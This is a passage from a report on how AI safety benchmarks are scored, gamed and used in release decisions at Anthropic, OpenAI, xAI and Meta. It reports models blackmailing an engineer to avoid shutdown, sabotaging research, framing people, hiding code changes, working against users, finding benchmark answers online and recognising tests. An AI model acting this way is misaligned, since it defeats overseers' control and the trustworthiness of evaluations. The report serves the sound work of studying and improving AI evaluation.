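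Strict scorers gave steadier results across different sets of prompts. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful detail, varied least (0.056), while HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's varied about two and a half times as much. The prompts mattered too, because HarmEval's were selected with a filter for toxic language and often led to answers in a grey area where scorers disagreed, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose people, or a refusal that went on to discuss the topic.

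The models' ranking was stable only at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest in every combination, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model moved across nine of the thirteen places, and a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. This is a problem for release decisions. A company doesn't need a benchmark to identify a model whose refusals have been removed, and more often wants to know whether a new model is a little safer than the last one.

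Khan and Hadfield-Menell looked at ten categories of harm separately. A category passed if its scores agreed more across different benchmarks than scores for different categories agreed within a single benchmark. Only four passed, and fraud had the widest margin (0.842 against 0.813). The other three, adult content, physical harm and economic harm, passed by less than 0.01. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice failed by less than 0.03.

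With margins that thin, the count of four out of ten matters less than how far some of the other categories fell short. Privacy scored 0.290 against 0.685, political campaigning 0.372 against 0.759, and the combined category of hate, harassment and violence 0.387 against 0.719. In these categories, a model's rank depended more on which benchmark it took than on how it handled the subject. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name only and call this part exploratory. The criterion is also demanding, because a model that refuses a lot will refuse in every category, which is enough to make a benchmark's category scores agree with each other.

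The study cannot establish which scorer was right, since no human panel judged the answers. It also does not separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions, and it did not include the largest commercial models. Still, a company can easily save a model's answers and run a second scorer over them, because scoring is a separate step from generating answers. If the model passes with one reasonable scorer and fails with another, the officers should hear both results before they decide. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also recommend that companies publish the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, and regularly check judges against the kind of answers that current models give.

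### From a failure rate to a risk

Even a scorer that everyone accepts gives only the share of answers that are bad, while a release decision depends on the harm those answers could cause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem from safety engineering, where risk combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. The paper reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in January 2026. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About 81% tested for known dangers with prompts fixed in advance, so a model could do well on all of these benchmarks and still fail in a way no one had thought of.

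One of their ten recommendations is to weight each failure rate by how often the situation arises in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of conversations, and 84.8% of sexual requests, which made up 5.93%. The refusal rates look fairly close, but the formula gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, 0.0012, which does not follow from its own formula.)

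The adjustment suits everyday harms better than the catastrophic ones that safety frameworks mostly address. Requests for help with a biological weapon are extremely rare, so weighting by frequency would make almost any failure rate look negligible, and the formula leaves out severity. Someone who wants such help will also ask more than once. If 2% of attempts succeed and each is independent, a person who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). For a determined attacker, the officers need to know how much effort it takes to get a harmful answer, and an average over single attempts is a poor guide to that.

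### Scores close to a limit

Yu and colleagues also complain that benchmarks usually report a single figure with no range of uncertainty. The omission matters most when the figure is near a limit. Suppose a model lies in answer to 490 of 1,000 questions, a rate of 0.49, and the company's limit is 0.50, as xAI's was. The thousand questions stand in for all the similar ones that the designers might have written. If they are a random sample, and the answers are independent, the 95% interval is

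0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.49 ± 0.03

or roughly 0.46 to 0.52. The limit lies inside that range, so the score cannot show that the model met it. A model with a true rate of 0.51 would score under 0.50 about one time in four. To show at this level of confidence that a model is under the limit, the company would need either a score just below 0.47 or, if the score stayed at 0.49, about 9,600 questions.

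A company could answer that its limit applies only to the score on these thousand questions. The model has then passed, but the company has no grounds for a general claim about the model's honesty. A policy can settle the matter beforehand by stating whether the score or the top of the interval must be under the limit. If the top of the interval must be under it, greater uncertainty makes it harder for the model to pass.

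Real tests are often much shorter. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, just under a threshold of 22.5. Averaging over ten trials removes much of the luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't reduce the luck in which 45 problems the test included. If the model reliably solves some problems and reliably fails the others, the interval for its success rate on problems of this kind runs from about 33% to 62%.

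On a long virology task, the same model scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8. This was the best of five attempts, so a sixth could have raised the score but not lowered it. The result mattered little because Anthropic was already applying the protections tied to the threshold. For a model without those protections, the number of attempts could have determined whether they were applied.

### When a rule-out test stops ruling anything out

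Another weakness of rule-out tests is that they become saturated when models begin to score near the top. The company then loses its evidence that the model is harmless, but it doesn't gain proof that the model is dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR observed in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, that benchmarks were saturating faster and faster.

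By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated many of its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, on the first attempt, and all of them when given thirty attempts. Anthropic wrote that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking. Its policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so saturation did not require a response, but the company added new monitoring for misuse.

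The AI research threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The model scored 0.6124 on one suite of research tasks, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out that ability, and exceeded most of the limits in another suite. Anthropic decided to retire some of these tests and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace such a researcher, even with three months of better tooling.

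At first, eleven people said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It found that each had either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. That may well be right, since the question was hard to interpret. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested danger, and a fairer check would have included some of the other eleven. Such a survey also has a construct validity problem, because it measures employees' opinions of a model their employer is about to launch.

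Besides relying on the survey, Anthropic prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and published it five days after the launch. Its policy would require such a report for a model above the threshold. Anthropic had promised these reports with the previous model so that compliance would not depend on a judgement this subjective.

For biology, Anthropic ran trials with people. In one, experts with doctorates used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Fewer errors would mean a more dangerous model, and Anthropic could rule out the higher threshold as long as the average stayed above 1.8. Anthropic had lowered this cutoff from 4.5 after consulting experts, but the result was above both. Trials like this are closer to the real danger than a quiz is, but they are slow and hard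 to compare. For example, the group using the previous model averaged 5.6 errors, but had four days instead of three.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty on the same day and dealt with it differently. It had judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, very capable at cybersecurity but below its High threshold. It had no definitive evidence that the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached High, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. The safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model to hit High, according to Fortune (2026). The system card makes a weaker claim, and a reader who saw only Altman's version would think a test had shown that the model reached High.

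Transformer's *Going in blind* called the methods companies were falling back on "flimsy" and quoted Chris Painter of METR, who feared that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". OpenAI's approach at least keeps a saturated test useful. If a policy requires safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out a danger, saturation triggers them without staff having to prove that the model is dangerous. If the policy requires action only on proof, the same test gives staff no evidence to support a call for safeguards.

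Adding safeguards also changes what the company has to test. Chan said that once a company can no longer argue that its model is incapable of harm, it has to argue that its refusals, filters and monitoring will work. The evidence for that comes largely from tests of harmful compliance, where the choice of scorer can change the measured unsafe rate from 12% to 97%.

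## How published tests come to be used inside AI companies

Companies write many of their own tests and borrow others. To assess Grok 4.20's knowledge of biology and chemistry, xAI used only tests that outsiders had published, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Companies adopt few of the published tests. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and a system card usually reports results for a small fraction of that number.

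### Why a company runs an outsider's test

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) applies a general theory that people adopt new information technology if they expect it to do its job, find it easy to use, believe that people who matter to them want them to use it, and have the equipment and support it needs. The paper concludes that public benchmarks mostly meet the last three conditions. But staff in product and policy jobs doubt that a public benchmark will do its job, because they don't think they can learn enough from one about how people will use the model.

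Companies use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) partly because it is cheap. They can run and score a multiple-choice test automatically, whereas for one of its own trials of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to recruit groups of eight to ten people, give them up to two days each, and have the consultancy Deloitte grade their work. But most published benchmarks are also cheap to run, so cost does not explain why companies chose the VCT over hundreds of others.

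A human baseline, meaning a score that people got on the same test, gives a company's staff a threshold they can defend without having to invent one, although danger does not necessarily begin at that score. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio supplied Anthropic with both the VCT and a set of "creative biology" questions. Anthropic used expert virologists' average score on the VCT as its threshold. Nobody had yet measured how people did on the creative biology questions, though SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%. Anthropic could not decide what score should count as passing, and used the questions only as a weak signal of whether models were improving.

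A company is also more likely to use a test that addresses a danger it already has a policy on. The VCT covers the practical laboratory problems that have stopped some would-be weapon makers, so it is relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons. A test of a danger that no framework mentions has no obvious place in the report that goes to the officers.

Companies also use tests that their rivals use. Anthropic notes that the major developers share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, so staff could get it without negotiating with its authors. Smaller developers have also started using it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a VCT score and places Beam "among the highest-performing models", which reads as much like a ranking as a warning. It is hard to tell how much of this is imitation and how much is a reasonable wish for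 comparable figures.

There is less evidence that regulators or customers caused companies to adopt particular safety tests. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, complained in Chow's 2025 article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the most virtuous companies were spending time and money on this work while others didn't have to. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they ran that year's biology tests because of their own frameworks. Customers have shaped benchmarks in general, since the first ones helped buyers choose between computers, but a customer choosing a model to write software has little reason to ask how well it answers virology questions.

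Few of these reasons apply to MACHIAVELLI, a well-regarded test of power-seeking in text adventure games. It is free and automated, and its builders included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which also helped to build the VCT. Yet it is absent from the system cards for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Grok 4.20, probably because adventure games look nothing like the work customers give a model, and because no company's framework has a threshold that a score in such a game would help show a model had crossed. Companies that want to study power-seeking can also write scenarios closer to their own products.

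### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. They wanted to find out whether models could help with practical laboratory work, including work that depends on unwritten knowledge learned from experienced colleagues. In a typical question, a researcher describes the virus they are growing, the cells and conditions they are using, and what has gone wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images.

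The VCT has 322 questions, according to SecureBio. They cover isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing tissue and troubleshooting experiments. The test includes methods that could serve both medicine and weapons but leaves out openly hazardous material, so companies can use it without handling instructions for a weapon. This omission also limits what a high score means. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the VCT does not measure "end-to-end biological misuse capability".

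The experts' average of 22.1% comes from virologists with doctorates, who answered questions in areas where they had declared expertise. It is so low partly because, in the version Anthropic used, an answer must include every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit. Later reports give slightly different baselines, such as 21.1% for the questions without images, but the differences are trivial compared with the models' lead.

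| Model | When | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | By April 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

By the time the VCT came out, models had been ahead of the average expert for at least ten months. GPT-5.5 outscored every individual expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol working without OpenAI's coding software.

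High scores on multiple-choice tests sometimes come from clues in the wording. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model also scored about 61% on a revised version designed to resist such shortcuts, which is some reassurance. Scores on both versions leave out questions the model refused, so they measure what the model knows, not what an ordinary user could get from it.

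The VCT team sent its results to the major companies months before publication. According to Chow, xAI responded with the draft framework of February 2025, which acknowledged the work and contained the 15% example limit. OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 with new protections against biological misuse. Anthropic had published VCT scores in its system cards without proposing specific safeguards, and Google declined to comment. Only xAI's response has a documented link to the test, and the draft said only that xAI would "potentially utilize" certain safeguards. OpenAI may have planned its protections regardless of the VCT results.

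### The decision on Claude Opus 4

A month after the VCT's publication, Anthropic applied the stricter protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard to Claude Opus 4. Every earlier Anthropic model had launched under the less demanding ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 requires stronger barriers to misuse and enough security to keep sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic's policy at the time called for ASL-3 if a model reached the relevant threshold or, as the company explained, if it had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below that threshold.

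Anthropic's system card compares three models, and the pattern of their scores suggests that the VCT was not responsible, despite the timing.

| Evidence | Anthropic's limit | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Weapons planning trial | 2.8 times the control group | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules danger out; above 0.8 indicates it | – | 0.55 | 0.83 |
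| Long virology task 2 | As for task 1 | – | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 better than experts | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Safeguards applied | – | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

All three models exceeded the limit on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but two of them launched under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Anthropic called the test saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts, so staff had no reason, based on the VCT, to treat Claude Opus 4 differently from the other two.

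The planning trial showed a difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Participants tried to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only basic internet resources, while the others also used one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The control group averaged 25% of the available marks, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times the control group's score.

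This ratio was below the 2.8 limit, so a company that looked only at the number could have kept the model under ASL-2. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible with such small groups, since the control group's score had a margin of error of 13 points either way. If its true average had been 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 3.2. However, every participant's plan contained a critical failure, and Anthropic considers written trials much weaker evidence than laboratory attempts would be.

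Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days. They reported substantially greater risk from Claude Opus 4 in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, and only modest changes from Claude Sonnet 4. Results on the long virology tasks also suggested that Claude Opus 4 posed more risk, though less clearly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored too high on both tasks for Anthropic to rule out danger from those results alone, but it still launched under ASL-2. On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic gave these results little weight because it found the human grading unreliable.

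Outsiders therefore contributed a good deal to the ASL-3 decision, but mostly through work that Anthropic had commissioned. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped build the long virology tasks, and Deloitte graded the planning trial. Preparation also made the decision easier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had begun implementing the standard before it had a model that needed it. When the evidence came out close to the threshold, the officers did not have to choose between a long delay and a launch with weaker protections. The VCT may have been part of why Anthropic started that work early, but the company did not give it as a reason.

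### OpenAI's High rating for biology

In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 was below its High threshold in every category, although the model had scored about twice as well as experts on the VCT. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that coming models would reach High. By then o3 and other models had early versions of the planned safeguards. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported.

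OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a set separate from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). People averaged 40% on these questions, and even GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored higher. SecureBio also gave the agent 25 VCT questions, ten that o3 could answer and fifteen that it usually could not. The agent succeeded on the first group and failed on the second.

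The agent did better on tasks where it helped to search for and combine sources. SecureBio gave it ten questions from World-Class Biology, a test of very rare expertise, and it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 tended to get wrong, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models. SecureBio's virologists also found the agent better at tracking down obscure publications and answering long, multi-part requests.

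OpenAI separately asked seven specialists to try a version without refusals for three to five hours each. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could turn days of research into minutes. They also found errors that could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of a High ability. It chose the High rating as a precaution, reasoning that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together put a model over it.

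As with Claude Opus 4, the VCT score did not distinguish the model that got stricter treatment from the one that didn't. The VCT's builders had more influence as invited testers than through the published benchmark. They had also used its method to write private tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and OpenAI's card covers those tests too.

The VCT is now even less likely to change a rating at OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in biology, which leaves only the Critical level above them. When OpenAI checked whether ChatGPT agent reached Critical, experts from Signature Science tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. Questions about failed laboratory experiments are poor evidence of that ability, whatever the score. OpenAI still lists a multiple-answer virology troubleshooting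 test in its system card for GPT-Rosalind 5.5.

xAI does claim a direct effect. After reporting Grok 4.20's results on the VCT and other biology and chemistry tests, xAI wrote that it had added filters on users' requests "in response to these results". But Grok 4 had similar filters in August 2025, eight months earlier, so the sentence probably describes an older decision.

### Cybench, time horizons and Petri

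Cybench is a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the exercises without guidance, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI treated this result as a reason not to add safeguards, concluding that the model did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because its score did "not exceed the current frontier of capabilities".

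The argument has some merit if attackers can already use a better model, but it is weak because that model may have protections that the new one lacks, and because the score it treats as acceptable rises whenever a rival improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93% of the exercises on the first attempt two months earlier, so by this reasoning xAI could have nearly doubled Grok's score again without treating the model as more dangerous. No required action depended on the score at Anthropic either.

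To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, records which ones the model completes, and estimates the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The result is in minutes or hours and is easy to explain to an executive, which probably accounts for some of its popularity. OpenAI names the time horizon and the VCT as independent evaluations that "supplement" those under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's officers can take the time horizon into account, but no particular length requires them to act.

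Petri is Anthropic's tool for auditing a model's behaviour. Testers write short descriptions of situations, and Petri turns them into detailed scenarios that pressure the model to misbehave. xAI built its own auditing tool from Petri's second version, so a tool can spread to a competitor if it saves enough work. xAI then modified the scenarios to make them more realistic, and its figures are not directly comparable with anyone else's.

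In the audit, Grok 4.20 worked against its users in 14% of the sabotage scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. But when the deploying business's instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributed this increase to the model's greater obedience to such instructions. The company published the finding but named no threshold or new safeguard for it, so in this case it used Petri's results only for disclosure.

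### What practitioners told interviewers

These cases come from companies' own accounts, which tend to make decisions look orderly. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues instead interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. They included a nurse, a venture capitalist, several engineers and a chief technology officer. The researchers asked what benchmarks were for, how people chose one, how satisfied they were, and what risks they saw in using benchmarks to make decisions.

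Nearly everyone in Hardy and colleagues' study used benchmarks to compare models, usually a new version with an old one. The study found that a low score could stop a model, but a high score did not clear it for release. A research scientist working on a product described late nights when results were worse than the team expected and colleagues tried to "slip in another checkpoint" before release. A research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

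In contrast, a software developer had seen people make small code changes because of benchmarks but never base a launch decision on one. The accounts may differ because they come from different employers, or because people have different ideas of what counts as a launch decision. For example, replacing a checkpoint the night before release changes what the public gets, even if the launch date stays the same.

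The sample is small, and the researchers found some of the interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. Most of the benchmarks the interviewees discussed measured usefulness, not danger, so the study is better evidence about ordinary product teams than about the officers who apply a safety framework. Still, Anthropic's treatment of the planning trial fits the pattern, because a result within the limit was not enough to clear Claude Opus 4. Its treatment of the VCT does not fit, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 both had a bad result, and that result stopped neither model.

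Interviewees were less willing to rely on public tests when evaluating safety. One research scientist built safety benchmarks in-house because they checked company-specific rules. Others wanted subject experts to write the questions and marking scheme, or wanted people to try the model freely, since a benchmark might be obsolete within a few years.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several tests that were new to Turner, including one called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Because the results are private, the model cannot have read them during training or found them online, and no one outside OpenAI can run the test on another company's model.

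## How scores are gamed and how it is detected

Private tests such as Bio-Probe protect against a problem that affects any score people care about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A model's honesty score may be a fair guide to its honesty while nobody is trying to improve the score. Once engineers work on the score itself, they will find changes that raise it without making the model more honest, and these are often easier than real improvements.

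A safety score can be distorted without any effort to game the test, as with safetywashing, where a model's general ability raises its score. A company can also distort a score through its own choices, in four main ways.

| What the company does | Trace it leaves | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the test or close copies | The score gets worse on new questions of the same kind | Private or newly written questions |
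| Submits a special version | The released model scores differently | Rerunning the test on the released model |
| Chooses which runs or tests to report | Results are missing | A rule, fixed beforehand, that every run must be reported |
| Alters the protocol but keeps the test's name | Outsiders cannot reproduce the score | A published protocol, and an older model scored both ways |

A model that can browse the web may find benchmark answers online without having trained on them. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models doing this. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Leaked answers can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra got a full score on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the software flaws during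 training. OpenAI wrote a second version using flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

Selective reporting is the hardest form of gaming for outsiders to detect, because the company withholds the evidence. It can also greatly weaken a limit when models score close to it. Suppose a company's policy allows a model to lie on at most half of 1,000 questions, and the company tests ten candidate versions, each with a true lying rate of 51%. Each version has about a one-in-four chance of passing by luck. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one version passing would be about 95%. Real candidates resemble one another and answer the same questions, so the true chance would be lower, but reporting only the best result would still make the limit easier to meet than the policy suggests.

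A developer may have a good reason to alter a benchmark's protocol. The computer scientist Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. OpenAI had changed the procedure. Reiter thought the change was perhaps justifiable, but it made comparison with other systems meaningless. xAI's unexplained changes to MASK create the same problem for a safety score.

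A company that wants to launch a model benefits from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, and it can get one by testing badly. It might allow the model few attempts, give it no tools, or test a version that refuses the questions. Keeping the test questions private does not reveal this. The best check is for someone else to run the test and try harder to bring out the model's abilities.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

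The best-known case of a special version involved a ranking of ability, not a safety test. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

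A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, which the software developer Willison reproduced on his blog, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That rating put Maverick second on the LMArena leaderboard. After users complained that the model did worse elsewhere, LMArena added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

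LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The submitted version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for style, that version dropped to fifth, so style explains part of its success but probably not all of it. The ranks exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same rating.

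Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not tell readers that the result applied only to the experimental model, not the public one. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to tighten its own policies. Willison told a reporter, in comments that appear in the AI Incident Database, that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had earned it.

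Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven results on unfinished software at the services running the model. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

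Outsiders found the discrepancy within days because they could download Maverick and LMArena was willing to test it. Safety scores are harder to check this way because companies often run safety tests on a model without its filters, while outsiders using the public product get the model and the filters together.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how companies chose which Chatbot Arena scores to publish. A provider could test many versions in private and publish the score of only one. The researchers combined data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a sample of votes from the first three months of 2025, they found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, all tested shortly before Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

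If a provider tests *N* versions and publishes the highest score, that score is on average higher than a single version would have earned:

E[max(score₁, …, scoreₙ)] > E[score of one version]

Part of the gain is luck, and part may come from choosing a version that voters do prefer. The study gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more versions cannot reduce the gain within the same simulation. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

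Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that is allowed to discard the lower score can benefit from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

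LMArena sees it as a benefit that private testing helps a company find its best model. That is reasonable when a company is choosing between two good candidates, but the company may come to judge models by how well they please Arena voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks hardly benefited. LMArena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

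Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues thought only favoured companies knew they could test many versions, while LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

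The study recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a provider may test at once, perhaps at three. It also asked for fairer rules on how often models appear and when LMArena removes them. LMArena kept private testing, but agreed that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes should remove most of the luck, but the public still does not see how the rejected versions did. Willison had similarly complained that LMArena's first response ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and hide all but the winner.

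A company choosing between checkpoints could use the same remedy for a safety test. After picking a version, it would test that version again on new questions and report the second score.

### Blackmail tests and Claude

Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 to a chatbot leaderboard, but no public case shows as clearly that a company did this for a safety score. In the best-documented case of a distorted safety score, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained a model on close copies of the test.

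One test places a model in a fictional company and gives it a goal and a chance to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. In response, Anthropic had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, and trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

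Kutasov and colleagues tested the explanation on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with three tests that measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

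They then trained another copy on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but the copy's score improved just as much with at most about a tenth of the data, and it did better on a separate automated audit of its behaviour. A good test score was therefore better evidence of good behaviour in this copy than in the one trained for the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training for a test can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without much reducing the misalignment itself.

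Anthropic had been trying to fix a real fault, and it did not rely on the score when it launched Haiku 4.5. It left the full results out of the system card because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, which Anthropic thought made its behaviour unrepresentative. Anthropic was less careful in its later publicity. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter summary of the research, credits Haiku 4.5 and every later Claude model with a perfect score, although Haiku 4.5 was trained on near copies of the test.

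Anthropic has since set stricter rules. In its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it built no near copies of its alignment tests for training. It used canary strings, unusual runs of characters that mark a file so that developers can filter it out, to help exclude public test sets. When an audit finds a subtle fault, staff write a small test that reproduces it, try fixes against that test, and train on material that differs from both the audit and the test. They do not train or tune the model against the audits themselves. These rules are sensible partly because repeatedly adjusting a model and retesting it can spoil a test even if the model never trains on it.

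Anthropic judged the remaining risk low. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to confirm this, but they can write new scenarios. In later work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AI agents in new simulated workplace scenarios altered records and hid a code change. Anthropic had by then largely solved the original blackmail test.

### Evaluation awareness

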